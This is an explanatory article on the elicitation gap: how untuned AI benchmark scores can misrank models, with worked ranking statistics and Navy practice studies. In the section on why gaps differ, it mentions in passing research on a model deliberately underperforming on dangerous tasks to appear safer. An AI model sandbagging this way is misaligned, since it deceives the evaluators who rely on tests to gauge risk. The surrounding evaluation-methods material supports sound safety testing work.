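# The elicitation gap: how early or untuned measurements can misrank systems

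## What the elicitation gap is and when it reverses a ranking

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a system gets on a first test and the score it reaches after practice, tuning or a better choice of tools. The term comes from AI testing, but the idea also applies to anything that improves with effort, including people. An early test usually understates what a system can do. If it understates one system more than another, it can rank the two in the wrong order.

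Trying different prompts reversed the ranking of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) first used the plain instruction from HELM, a widely used testing framework, and Gemini led by 84.0% to 81.1%. They then tried other prompts, such as ones that asked for step-by-step reasoning or added worked examples, and took each model's best result. GPT-4o rose to 90.7% and Gemini only to 84.2%. Anyone who had picked Gemini on the first test and then tuned its prompt would have scored 6.5 points lower than if they had picked and tuned GPT-4o.

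The early lead was fragile. The 95% confidence intervals for the two early scores overlap, while those for the late scores do not. When the researchers ran the same plain instruction through different software, GPT-4o was already ahead, 84.6% to 77.3%.

### The terms

AI developers build a language model in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Users can then put the finished model inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which it acts, reads the result and acts again.

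Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out what a system can do, and it can draw on any of these layers. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and using agent scaffolds. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* uses the word more broadly, treating post-training itself as elicitation.

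The early score is a system's score before elicitation effort, and the late score is its score afterwards. The attainable score is the score a system reaches after a stated amount of effort, and the elicitation gap is the attainable score minus the early score. One model can have several gaps, so a reported gap should specify how both scores were obtained. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in areas such as programming, system administration and web research. The base model succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 reached 30% in the same simple scaffold. METR's most elaborate scaffold, which generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one a second model rated highest, raised that version's score to 38%. The gap was therefore 33 points from the base model and 8 points from the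 released version, though the 8-point gap was not statistically significant. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so better prompting might have raised the 5%.

The definition includes the amount of effort because there is no natural place to stop. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, and concedes that there will always be some way to improve the score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger computing budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer, and still called its results a conservative lower bound, since cleverer search might raise them again. No one can therefore measure "eventual capability" without setting a limit on effort.

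Some safety researchers want more than a score under a budget. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might achieve in a given deployment. A procedure provides that bound only under certain conditions, which also need testing. Even then, the bound applies only to one set of circumstances. If a developer publishes a model openly, later advances in scaffolding or post-training can make it more capable than it was when tested.

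METR's GPT-4 experiments, published in March 2024, are an early use of the phrase "elicitation gap". According to METR's guide to autonomy evaluations, such measurements allow very approximate estimates of how a model would perform after more elicitation. A related term at the time was "post-training enhancements", meaning tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning added to an existing model. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel describe a way to compare such gains by expressing each as the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training computation to get the same improvement. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies the phrase "elicitation gap" to academic publishing, where papers report on models tested with less elicitation than was available.

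### The condition for a reversal

Take two systems, A and B, and fix one budget of effort for both. Write $e$ for a system's early score, $t$ for its attainable score and $g = t - e$ for its gap. Suppose B is the better system at that budget, so that $t_B > t_A$. A leads on the early test when

$$e_A > e_B.$$

Since $e = t - g$, this is the same as

$$t_A - g_A > t_B - g_B,$$

and moving the terms around gives

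$$g_B - g_A > t_B - t_A.$$

The weaker system leads early exactly when the stronger system's gap exceeds the weaker one's by more than the stronger system's lead in attainable score. In the GSM8K case, GPT-4o's gap was 9.6 points and Gemini's was 0.2. The difference of 9.4 points exceeds GPT-4o's late lead of 6.5 by 2.9 points, which was Gemini's early lead.

If every system has the same gap, every score is too low by the same amount and the ranking is still correct. The left side of the inequality is then zero, which cannot exceed a positive lead. Unequal gaps can also preserve the ranking. If each system shows 80% of its attainable score on the early test, the better systems have larger gaps, but the difference between two gaps is only a fifth of the difference between the attainable scores, which is too small to reverse the systems' order.

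The table applies the condition to four pairs of models from Aali and colleagues. The first model in each pair has the higher late score, which is the best score that any of the prompting methods produced. Scores are percentages.

| Pair and test | Early scores | Late scores | Difference in gaps | Late lead | Early order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash (GSM8K) | 81.1, 84.0 | 90.7, 84.2 | 9.4 | 6.5 | wrong |
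| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 Mini (medical calculations) | 21.0, 34.0 | 35.3, 34.7 | 13.6 | 0.6 | wrong |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o (average of seven tests) | 64.8, 61.0 | 69.8, 65.9 | 0.1 | 3.9 | right |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 4B (average of seven tests) | 57.2, 47.8 | 64.2, 60.4 | −5.6 | 3.8 | right |

The medical pair's scores meet the condition for a reversal, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. OpenAI's o3 Mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step without being told to, and it gained almost nothing from better prompts. Claude gained 14 points, and a simple request to reason first was enough to get most of them. That put Claude 0.6 points ahead, which is well within the margin of error, so o3 Mini's early lead of 13 points became a tie rather than a reversal.

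In the last pair, the gaps are very unequal but the order still holds. Qwen, a much smaller model, gained 12.6 points against Llama's 7.0, which cut Llama's lead from 9.4 points to 3.8. All six models the researchers tested kept the same order on the seven-test average, early and late, but the order changed on five of the seven individual tests. A ranking reverses only when the trailing model's gap exceeds the leader's by more than the early lead, and averaging over many tests tends to even out the gaps.

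### Why gaps differ between systems

Formatting accounts for some of the largest differences. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, tested five unnamed language models before and after an automatic method rewrote the instructions for each. On a task that involved extracting information from delivery notes, Model B's score rose from 24.6 to 73.1, overtaking Model C, whose score went from 69.2 to 69.3. Model B had been returning empty values where the task called for data, and the new instructions fixed this. On a word problem about trees, Model D gave the correct answer, 91, but ended its sentence with "after 10 years". The scoring program took the last number it found, 10, and marked the answer wrong. The researchers did not repeat the tuning to see how much its results vary, and the work is hard to reproduce because the models are unnamed, but a 48-point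 rise is hard to attribute to chance.

Automatic tuning can also lower a model's score. On a task where the model acts as a product consultant, Model C ranked first of the five before tuning, with 68.2, and last after it, with 64.9. An evaluator who kept the old instructions for Model C would have ranked it fourth. So a late score is a fair estimate of the attainable score only if the evaluator can return to the earlier settings when the new ones do worse.

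A second cause is that a system may be tested with settings tuned for its rival. METR developed its scaffolds mainly on GPT-4 and then used them on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it acknowledged that equal effort might have raised the older model's results. GPT-4's advantage was about as large as the whole effect of its post-training, so equal effort probably would not have reversed the order. A reversal is more likely when systems are close. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studies embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults changed the leaderboard. When the others were given their worst prompts instead, any model in the study could be brought to first place, including one that had been last. This second result is an upper limit on what manipulation could achieve, since it assumes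 that one party sets every model's prompt.

Testing systems with too little time or computation favours whichever one starts fast. METR's AI R&D evaluation report compared human experts with AI agents on machine learning research problems. The agents were built on two 2024 models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the agents outscored the humans when each had two hours, but the humans beat the best agent when each had eight. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times faster, while the humans made better use of extra time. Those agents are long out of date, but the example shows that a ranking can reverse when systems get more time, and a test that stopped at two hours would not have shown this.

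Missing or unsuitable tools have a similar effect. If a question requires a web page and the model has no browser, an evaluator can learn little from its score about how well it would have used one. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that require browsing and reading files. On the harder tasks, the difference between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point figure excludes runs that hit a software fault; counting them as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the working loop.

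Refusals also lower scores, and some developers train their models to refuse more readily than others do. A model that declines a computer security exercise on ethical grounds gets the same zero as a model that tries and fails. METR (2024), in guidelines published alongside the GPT-4 experiments, adds another cause, which is that models sometimes mistakenly claim to be unable to do something, such as use the internet. Redwood Research also considers the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms on dangerous tasks to appear safer than it is.

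Only some failures on an early test belong to the elicitation gap. METR's guidelines call a failure "spurious" if a small fix removes it on almost any set of tasks, as with truncated instructions or a refusal, and "real" if no obvious fix exists, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept. A middle group, "tradeoffs", covers failures where a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of budget. METR advises evaluators to correct spurious failures and to accept real ones that remain after a good-faith attempt to fix them. It described the scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet fully tried.

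### Three questions that need different measurements

People use test scores to find out what a system does now, what it could do, and which of two systems is better. A single score is rarely enough to answer all three questions.

An early score may accurately measure what a system does now. A company that will use a model with its default instructions and no tuning should test it that way, over enough runs to give a stable average. The early ranking is then correct for that company's purpose, even if another model would win after a month of work that the company won't do.

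A safety tester wants to know what a system could do, so average performance is the wrong target. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes estimating average performance, which large samples are suited to, from finding the upper limit, which means giving a system enough resources to work around incidental failures. A 20-point shortfall matters a great deal to the tester, even if every other model has the same shortfall, because the tester compares the score with a danger level, not with other models' scores.

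If two systems fall short of their attainable scores by the same amount, the shortfalls cancel out in a comparison, and the evaluator doesn't need to know either attainable score. But equal elicitation is hard to define. Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt. Sadjoli and colleagues call this "model-centric" and argue that someone choosing a model for a particular application should instead run the same tuning procedure on each one, which leaves each with a different prompt. Evaluators could also equalize spending or hours of engineering work, and each of these definitions may produce a different winner. Starace notes that METR, when measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the rest. That can be sensible if the aim is to find out how far the leading models reach, but a ranking of those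 models against the others would rest on unequal elicitation.

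## How to check whether early and late rankings agree

Suppose an evaluator tests five systems, tunes all of them and tests them again. The scores below are invented.

| System | Early score | Late score | Gap | Early rank | Late rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 70 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 58 | 81 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 51 | 66 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 47 | 83 | 36 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 40 | 55 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

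Every system improved, but D gained 36 points and A only 8, so D rose from fourth place to first and A fell to third. B and E kept their places. How closely the early and late rankings agree depends partly on the measure used.

### Rho, tau, pairwise accuracy and regret

Spearman's rho uses the distance each system moved in the ranking. If $d_i$ is the difference between a system's early and late rank, then for $n$ systems without ties

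$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The differences for A to E are 2, 0, 1, 3 and 0. Their squares add up to 14, so rho is 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. Squaring gives large moves more weight, so D's jump of three places accounts for 9 of the 14.

Kendall's tau uses pairs. Five systems form ten pairs, and a pair is concordant if the same system leads on both tests and discordant if the lead changes hands. With $N_c$ concordant and $N_d$ discordant pairs,

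$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The lead changes in four pairs (A and B, A and D, B and D, C and D) and stays the same in the other six, so tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.20.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that keep their order, which here is 6 of 10, or 60%. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, call it "decision accuracy" because they use it to measure how often a small experiment picks the better of two options. Without ties, it equals $(\tau+1)/2$, so it is tau on a different scale. Guessing would get half the pairs right on average, so 60% is only 10 percentage points better than chance.

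Unlike these measures, regret shows how many points an evaluator loses by choosing the wrong system. It is the best late score minus the late score of the early leader, or 83 − 70 = 13 points. It also shows how much a longer shortlist helps. An evaluator who could tune both A and B would choose B, which scores 81, and the regret would fall to 2 points.

### When the average and the top choice disagree

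Rho and tau average agreement over the whole ranking, but someone choosing a system usually cares about one position in the ranking. The table keeps the early scores fixed and changes the late ones.

| Late scores of A, B, C, D, E | Rho | Tau | Pairs in order | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 81, 66, 83, 55 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 6 of 10 | 13 |
| 70, 83, 66, 60, 55 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 9 of 10 | 13 |
| 83, 55, 66, 70, 81 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 4 of 10 | 0 |

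In the middle row, only A and B have swapped places. Agreement looks excellent, but choosing the early leader is as large a mistake as before. In the bottom row, the order of the four systems behind A has completely reversed, yet the early leader is still the right choice.

One remedy is to give more weight to the top of the list. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses how to pick the best pretrained model for a task without fine-tuning every candidate. It rejects checking only whether the predicted winner won as too strict, and instead uses a version of tau that gives more weight to pairs of high scorers. Regret is easier to interpret because it is measured in the test's own points and is small when the chosen model scores close to the best one.

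A high overall tau can also hide errors between close competitors. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) studied very short versions of standard tests, some with only ten questions. Such a version can have a tau of around 0.74 with the full test when the models range from very weak to strong. But on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, no method of picking ten questions ordered two models 2 points apart correctly more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, many methods, including random selection, were right over 90% of the time. Yauney and colleagues therefore report the smallest difference between two models at which a short test orders them correctly at least 80% of the time. When they used 25 questions to compare models of one size, 51% of the pairs were too close to meet that standard. An evaluator with a shortlist is usually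 comparing systems this similar, so a high tau across a wide range of models can be misleading.

### How much disagreement random error explains

Two measurements of the same systems will differ somewhat even if nothing has changed. The amount depends on each measurement's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems and not from random error. Charles Spearman worked out the effect, known as attenuation:

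$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{early}} \times R_{\text{late}}}.$$

If the true order is unchanged and the early and late tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the expected correlation is √0.54, or about 0.73. The observed rho of 0.30 should therefore be compared with 0.73 rather than 1. For the five systems, those reliabilities correspond to random errors with standard deviations of about 5.5 points on an early score and 3.6 on a late one.

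Reversing the formula gives an estimate of the correlation without random error. For example, dividing 0.30 by 0.73 gives 0.41. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, applied this correction to rank correlations between psychological tasks, and one correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.90. They warned that the result is an estimate based on other estimates, and used it only as an illustration. The correction can also produce a correlation above 1, which is impossible. An observed 0.80, for example, would become 1.09.

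Reliability depends on how much the systems differ as well as on the size of the errors. In one of Hedge and colleagues' tasks, people pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed, while the arrows around it pointed the same way or the opposite way. In their first study, reaction times in the two conditions had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, with typical errors of 24 and 32 milliseconds. The difference between the two times had a smaller typical error, 15 milliseconds, but a reliability of only 0.40, because people varied much less in how much the conflicting arrows slowed them than in their overall speed.

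Keeping only the top early performers leaves a group of similar systems, which lowers the correlation between their early and late scores. An elicitation gap is a difference between two scores, so ranking systems by gap will often be less reliable than ranking them by either score.

### Measuring the noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest agreement an evaluator can expect between two rankings when the true order has not changed. The evaluator can estimate it by splitting a test's questions into two random halves, ranking all the systems on each half and correlating the two rankings. The systems are the same in both halves, so any disagreement comes from random error. A single split may give a high correlation by chance, so the evaluator repeats this many times and averages the correlations to get $r$.

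That average is the reliability of a test half as long, so it understates the reliability of the full test. The usual conversion is the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$. If the halves correlate at 0.43 on the early test and 0.82 on the late test, the formula gives full-test reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.90, which put a ceiling of 0.73 on the correlation between the two tests.

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, used the same idea with random subsets instead of halves. Their tool searches more than 20 collections of test questions for those relevant to a use that someone describes, such as answering questions about Hinduism. They checked whether eight language models ranked the same way on the retrieved questions as on an established test of the same ability. The retrieved set was usually smaller, which lowers the tau it could reach, so they drew subsets of matching size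 from the established test and computed tau between each subset's ranking and the full test's ranking. They used the average over 50 trials as the ceiling.

As a further check, Diddee and colleagues compared pairs of subsets. On most tasks the subsets' agreement was close to the ceiling, but the retrieved questions often agreed far less, sometimes with a tau near zero or below. The small number of questions could not explain this, and the researchers concluded that the retrieved questions measured something different or were scored differently. Their method makes the ceiling slightly too high because each subset is also part of the full test. Comparing halves that share no questions avoids this.

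Splitting a test measures only the error that comes from the choice of questions. A late score also depends on how well the tuning happened to go, and measuring that requires tuning the same system again from the start.

### Low agreement may be real change

The halves are needed because the correlation between early and late scores does not measure the test's reliability alone. Random error lowers this correlation, but so can differences in how people improve with practice. Greene (1943), in *An Analysis of Random and Systematic Changes with Practice*, warned against treating it as reliability, as psychologists often did when they gave people the same test twice. Anyone who uses it to correct for unreliability removes the change they set out to study.

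Greene gave 394 boys at a trade school equivalent forms of twelve short tests on four consecutive days. In one test they used the left hand to mark 4-millimetre circles with a pencil. Scores on successive days correlated at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.78, but first-day scores correlated with fourth-day scores at only 0.29.

We can check from Greene's figures whether random error alone could produce this pattern. If it were the only cause, each correlation would be the square root of the product of two days' reliabilities. The correlation of days 1 and 2 times that of days 3 and 4 would then equal the correlation of days 1 and 4 times that of days 2 and 3, since both products contain the same four reliabilities. The products are 0.39 and 0.16, so the boys' order was probably changing. Some of the difference could come from good or bad form that lasted into the next day, but observers saw the boys' technique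 change from large, forceful movements to smaller, more direct ones.

Real changes in ranking also limit what a better early test can achieve. *DataDecide* (2025) points out that, in small trial runs of language models, a ranking at one scale can't predict that one option will overtake another at a larger scale. Adding test questions would reduce the random error but still wouldn't show that the order will change.

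### Floors, ties and small numbers of systems

If a test is so hard that every system scores near zero, the real differences between systems are tiny and random error largely determines the ranking. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models that answered between 0.06% and 0.81% of problems correctly on AIME, a mathematics competition, using 4,096 attempts per problem to establish their true order. Showing the models part of a correct solution spread their scores out and mostly preserved the order. With one attempt per problem, hints raised the ranking's tau with the true order by 0.33. Without hints, matching that tau took about five attempts per problem. But hints slightly change what the test measures, and extra attempts do not remove the resulting bias.

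Another way to get scores off the floor is to use a finer measure than right or wrong, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which training data would work best in larger ones. On one mathematics test, switching to such a measure raised their pairwise accuracy from 51%, about chance, to 90%. But when Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked their models by a similar measure, tau was only 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions. A finer measure is therefore worth using only after checking that it tracks the score of interest.

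When scores are near the floor, the ranking can also depend on the number of attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues compared a ranking of seven models by average score with a ranking by the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. Tau between the two was 0.62 with five attempts and 0.05 with fifty. On AIME, an easier test, the two rankings agreed up to fifty attempts. The two rankings on Humanity's Last Exam measure different things, so neither is wrong, but an evaluator who doesn't fix the late budget in advance could pick whichever one matched the early ranking. Scores close to 100% cause a similar problem because they leave too little room for systems to differ.

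Ties need an explicit rule. If C had scored 70 late, level with A, the formula used by You and colleagues would count the tied pair as zero, giving a tau of (5 − 4)/10 = 0.10, or a pairwise accuracy of 55%. Heineman and colleagues' definition counts a pair tied on only one of the two tests as wrong, which gives 50%. Ties distort the result more when the ranking itself comes from comparing systems' outputs two at a time. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025), a conversion of nine models' outputs left 88% of such comparisons tied, which changed the ranking built from them but not the rankings by overall scores such as accuracy.

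Near-ties are more common than exact ties, and an evaluator can exclude them by counting only pairs that differ by a stated margin. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does this for a method that predicts models' test scores from a few results. The predicted scores put 88.0% of pairs in the right order with a two-point margin and 92.1% with a five-point margin. For systems A to E, a five-point margin on the late scores removes two pairs (A and C, B and D). Five of the remaining eight pairs (63%) keep their order, so near-ties do not explain the poor agreement.

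With only five systems, though, a tau of 0.20 is weak evidence that the rankings agree. Of the 120 possible late orders, 49 agree with the early order on at least six of the ten pairs, so a random order would do as well 41% of the time. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only when at least nine pairs agree, which happens in 4% of random orders. Swapping two adjacent systems changes tau by 0.20 when there are five systems and by about 0.01 when there are twenty.

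An evaluator with few systems can learn more by comparing the two systems of most interest than by correlating the rankings of the whole group. A led D by 15 points early and trailed by 13 late. With the random errors assumed above, the standard errors of those differences are about 7.8 and 5.1 points, so each lead is roughly two standard errors or more. The reversal of A and D is therefore probably real, even though the correlation for the whole group is too imprecise to be much use. This conclusion still calls for some caution, because D was singled out only after the results were in, and a winner's score tends to include some luck.

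### Why agreement between neighbouring checkpoints can mislead

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often want to know how soon they can trust a ranking. In *FIN-bench-v2*, Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) used five models to choose tasks for a set of Finnish language tests. One of their four requirements was a stable ranking, so they computed tau between the models' rankings at each checkpoint and the next, and required an average of at least 0.7. They took a value near 1 to mean that the initial order lasts throughout training.

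It need not mean that. The order A, B, C, D, E can turn into the late order D, B, A, C, E through four exchanges of neighbours:

1. A, B, D, C, E
2. A, D, B, C, E
3. D, A, B, C, E
4. D, B, A, C, E

Tau between consecutive orders is 0.80, which passes comfortably, but tau between the first and last orders is 0.20. Six more exchanges could reverse the original order completely, bringing that tau to −1, and the average between consecutive orders would still be 0.80.

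Saving checkpoints more often raises the average further. If the four exchanges are spread over twenty comparisons, sixteen of them show no change and the average rises to 0.96, although the training and the final order are the same. The measure can also be too low, because random error can reorder closely matched models at every checkpoint while their long-run order holds. It does detect volatility, which is useful for rejecting erratic tasks. Kytöniemi and colleagues also left the earliest checkpoints out of the calculation, so it cannot show whether the first ranking was right.

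The direct test compares model rankings at each checkpoint with those at the final checkpoint. Heineman and colleagues did this to find how early a training run could stop without changing which of two models came out ahead. Replacing each checkpoint's score with a moving average over checkpoints improved predictions of the final ranking at almost every stage.

### A procedure

1. **Fix the late budget.** Before testing anything, write down how much tuning, computation and time each system will get, which tools it may use, how many attempts it has at each question and how those attempts turn into a score.

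2. **Tune every system equally.** State whether "equal" means the same procedure, spending or hours of work. Tune on different questions from those in the test, and keep a system's earlier settings if the new ones do worse.

3. **Repeat both measurements.** Run the early test more than once, and for the late score repeat the tuning as well as the test. If the budget allows several scaffolds, the repeats can also show how much of the variation comes from the scaffold.

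4. **Compare agreement with the noise ceiling.** Compute rho or tau directly between the early and late scores. Estimate the ceiling from repeats or halves within each stage, never from the correlation between the stages. Give the number of systems and the rule for ties. For systems A to E, the result would be a rho of 0.30 against a ceiling of 0.73, with a warning that five systems are too few to be sure of the difference.

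5. **Report regret.** Random error inflates it, because even among five equally good systems one will happen to score highest. To avoid this, pick the late winner on one half of the late test and measure its lead over the early leader on the other half, then swap the halves and average. If the systems are really equal, the result will average out at zero.

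## People practising video games and laboratory tasks

Around 1980, psychologists working for the US Navy needed tests they could give to the same sailors many times, for example to judge a training method or the effects of an unusual environment. People get better at most tests by taking them, and some improve more than others. If the sailors' ranking is still changing when an experiment begins, the researchers cannot separate the effect of the environment from the effect of practice.

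In *A video game for performance testing*, Jones, Kennedy and Bittner (1981) tried out an Atari game called Air Combat Maneuvering. Their 22 players each played ten games a day for 15 days. The ranking of the players kept changing for the first six days, or 60 games each, and then settled.

Researchers call the point after which people's relative standing stops changing "differential stabilisation". The average score may keep rising after that, as long as everyone improves by about the same amount. Krause and Woldstad (1983), in *Massed Practice*, say the practical sign is that correlations between sessions stay constant. Once standing has stabilised, the remaining elicitation gaps are about equal, so the current ranking matches the ranking late in practice, apart from random error.

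The amount of practice needed before a test stabilises varies widely. In *Microcomputer-based tests for repeated-measures*, 37 people took 14 short computer tests that had each stabilised in earlier work in fewer than five 90-second sessions. The spacing of attempts also matters. Krause and Woldstad gave 17 Navy men six tests of reasoning, perception and hand control, eight times each on the first day and four times on each of the next four days. Most of the tests took longer to stabilise than they had in earlier studies that left at least a day between attempts. The number of attempts alone is therefore not enough to tell how far people have got in learning a task.

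### Five Atari games

A ranking that has not yet settled may still be close to the final one. Dunlap, Bilodeau and Jones (1983), in *Differential Changes with Extended Practice*, analysed the scores of 18 Navy men who practised five Atari games, including Air Combat Maneuvering, for 15 working days each. Some of the men were probably among the 22 players in the 1981 study, which the paper cites for their average scores.

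The table divides the days into early (1 to 5), middle (6 to 10) and late (11 to 15). Each figure is the average correlation between the men's scores on a day in one period and their scores on a day in another, taken over all 25 pairs of days.

| Game | Early and middle | Middle and late | Early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Maneuvering | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Breakout | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
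| Race Car | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Slalom | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Surround | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

On Air Combat Maneuvering, a single day's score from the first week predicted a single day's score from the third week well, even though players' ranks were still changing during the first week. On Slalom and Surround, it predicted very little. Random error lowers all of these correlations, and averaging each man's scores over five days before ranking would give better agreement. The sample was only eighteen people, but averaging the correlations partly makes up for this. A simulation by Dunlap and colleagues suggests that the averaged correlations are about as precise as single correlations from 32 to 88 people.

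In Breakout, Slalom and Surround, neighbouring periods correlate most and the first and last correlate least. This pattern is called superdiagonal form because, in a grid of the correlations with the periods in order along both sides, the largest values lie just above the diagonal and the smallest is in the top right-hand corner. The other two games nearly fit the pattern.

Dunlap and colleagues repeated the experiment with 63 male students who had spent no more than two hours on Atari's home games. In each of 12 sessions, the students played five games for nine and a half minutes each, or nearly two hours per game in total, with Antiaircraft replacing Surround. This time all five games showed superdiagonal form, so the students' ranking gradually changed as they practised.

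### The search for abilities that appear late

Skilled players need less conscious attention than beginners. Rebert and Low (1978) noted that people playing Pong could make 300 to 400 hits while holding a conversation. Dunlap and colleagues reasoned that some people might be better than others at this automatic performance, and that the difference would show only after long practice. If so, an early test would miss it, however often researchers repeated the test. This mattered to the armed forces, which choose recruits with brief tests but care about how they perform after training.

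Dunlap and colleagues looked for such an ability using factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities, or factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. A late-appearing ability would correlate strongly with scores from late in practice, on one or more games, and less strongly with all earlier scores.

They found no convincing example. Among the Navy men, each factor corresponded to a particular game rather than a stage of practice. One factor, for example, correlated with Air Combat Maneuvering at 0.76 early, 0.91 in the middle and 0.90 late, but only weakly with most of the other scores.

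One factor in the students' results was a possible exception. Under one of three standard methods used to separate factors, its four strongest correlations were with scores from the second half of practice, spread over three games. But the weakest of these four was 0.71, and the fifth strongest, with scores from the first sessions of Breakout, was 0.70. The other two methods also linked the factor to early Breakout scores, so Dunlap and colleagues did not count it as late-appearing.

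This suggests that a short test could in principle measure the abilities that matter later. But the evidence comes only from similar games that people learn quickly, and Dunlap and colleagues accept that results could differ on other tasks. Their result also doesn't mean that the early ranking on a game is right, because the correlations still changed with practice.

### Three explanations for the changes

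Dunlap and colleagues give three reasons why correlations can change when no new ability appears. One is a change in random error, which weakens correlations. If people's scores become more consistent with practice, the correlations between games will rise. The Navy men's scores on Air Combat Maneuvering and Breakout correlated at 0.48 early and 0.65 late, and a drop in error could explain the increase.

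In superdiagonal form, the first and last practice periods correlate least. A steady drop or rise in error could not produce this pattern, because a different pair of periods would then correlate least. Random error alone also did not explain the correlations in Greene's study, in which trade-school boys practised marking circles.

The changing-task explanation is that a task draws on different abilities as people get better at it. A beginner may have to work out what the controls do, while an expert depends more on fine movement. In a well-known example, Fleishman and Rich (1963) measured how well 40 college students sensed the movement and position of their own limbs (kinaesthetic sensitivity), then gave them 40 one-minute trials on a two-handed coordination task. Sensitivity correlated with performance at only 0.03 on the first four trials, but at 0.40 on the last four. With 40 students,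 each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.3. Even so, the early scores gave no sign of an ability that seems to have mattered later and that a separate test had already measured.

The changing-person explanation is that the task draws on the same abilities throughout, but practice improves those abilities more in some people than in others. Alvares and Hulin defended this view in the early 1970s. It fits the correlations as well as the changing-task explanation does, and Dunlap and colleagues say no one has devised a general experiment to decide between the two.

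How to improve an early ranking depends on why it differs from the later one. If the cause is random error, repeating the early test will help. If the task changes, repetition won't help much, but a different early test might help, as the measure of kinaesthetic sensitivity did. If the people change, an evaluator may have to let them practise and see who improves.

### Enlisted sailors and flight students

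The US Navy selects pilots partly with a test in which candidates keep a crosshair on a moving aircraft. In the simpler of two tracking tasks, the aircraft moves up and down and the candidate follows it with a throttle in the left hand. In the more complex task, the aircraft moves all over the screen and the candidate follows it with a stick in the right hand. Pushing the stick forward moves the crosshair down, which takes some getting used to.

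Draheim, Sibley and colleagues (2025), in *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, gave these tasks to 119 enlisted sailors and 146 flight students, who were officers waiting to begin flight training. Everyone made three attempts on one day and three more a week later. The flight students had a head start because they had all taken the official test before, the Navy had selected them partly for their scores, and many had probably practised privately, since copies of the test circulate online.

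On the simpler task, the flight students' average lead over the enlisted sailors fell from 4.9 points on the first attempt to 1.7 on the sixth. The lead was no longer statistically significant from the fifth attempt onwards, though a small difference may have remained. On the more complex task, the lead fell from 18.4 points to 13.0 and was statistically significant throughout.

On both tasks, the early test ranked the groups correctly but overstated the gap between them. On the simpler task, the enlisted sailors gained 16.1 points and the flight students 12.9, a difference of 3.2 that was too small to overcome the flight students' early lead of 4.9. On the complex task, the enlisted sailors gained 5.5 points more than the flight students, who had led by 18.4.

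Individuals' ranks changed more. On the simpler task, Spearman's rho was 0.81 to 0.94 between consecutive attempts but 0.68 between the first and sixth. On the complex task, it was 0.92 to 0.97 between consecutive attempts and 0.78 between the first and sixth. The Atari studies found the same pattern, called superdiagonal form, in which correlations weaken as attempts get further apart, more than forty years earlier and in much smaller groups.

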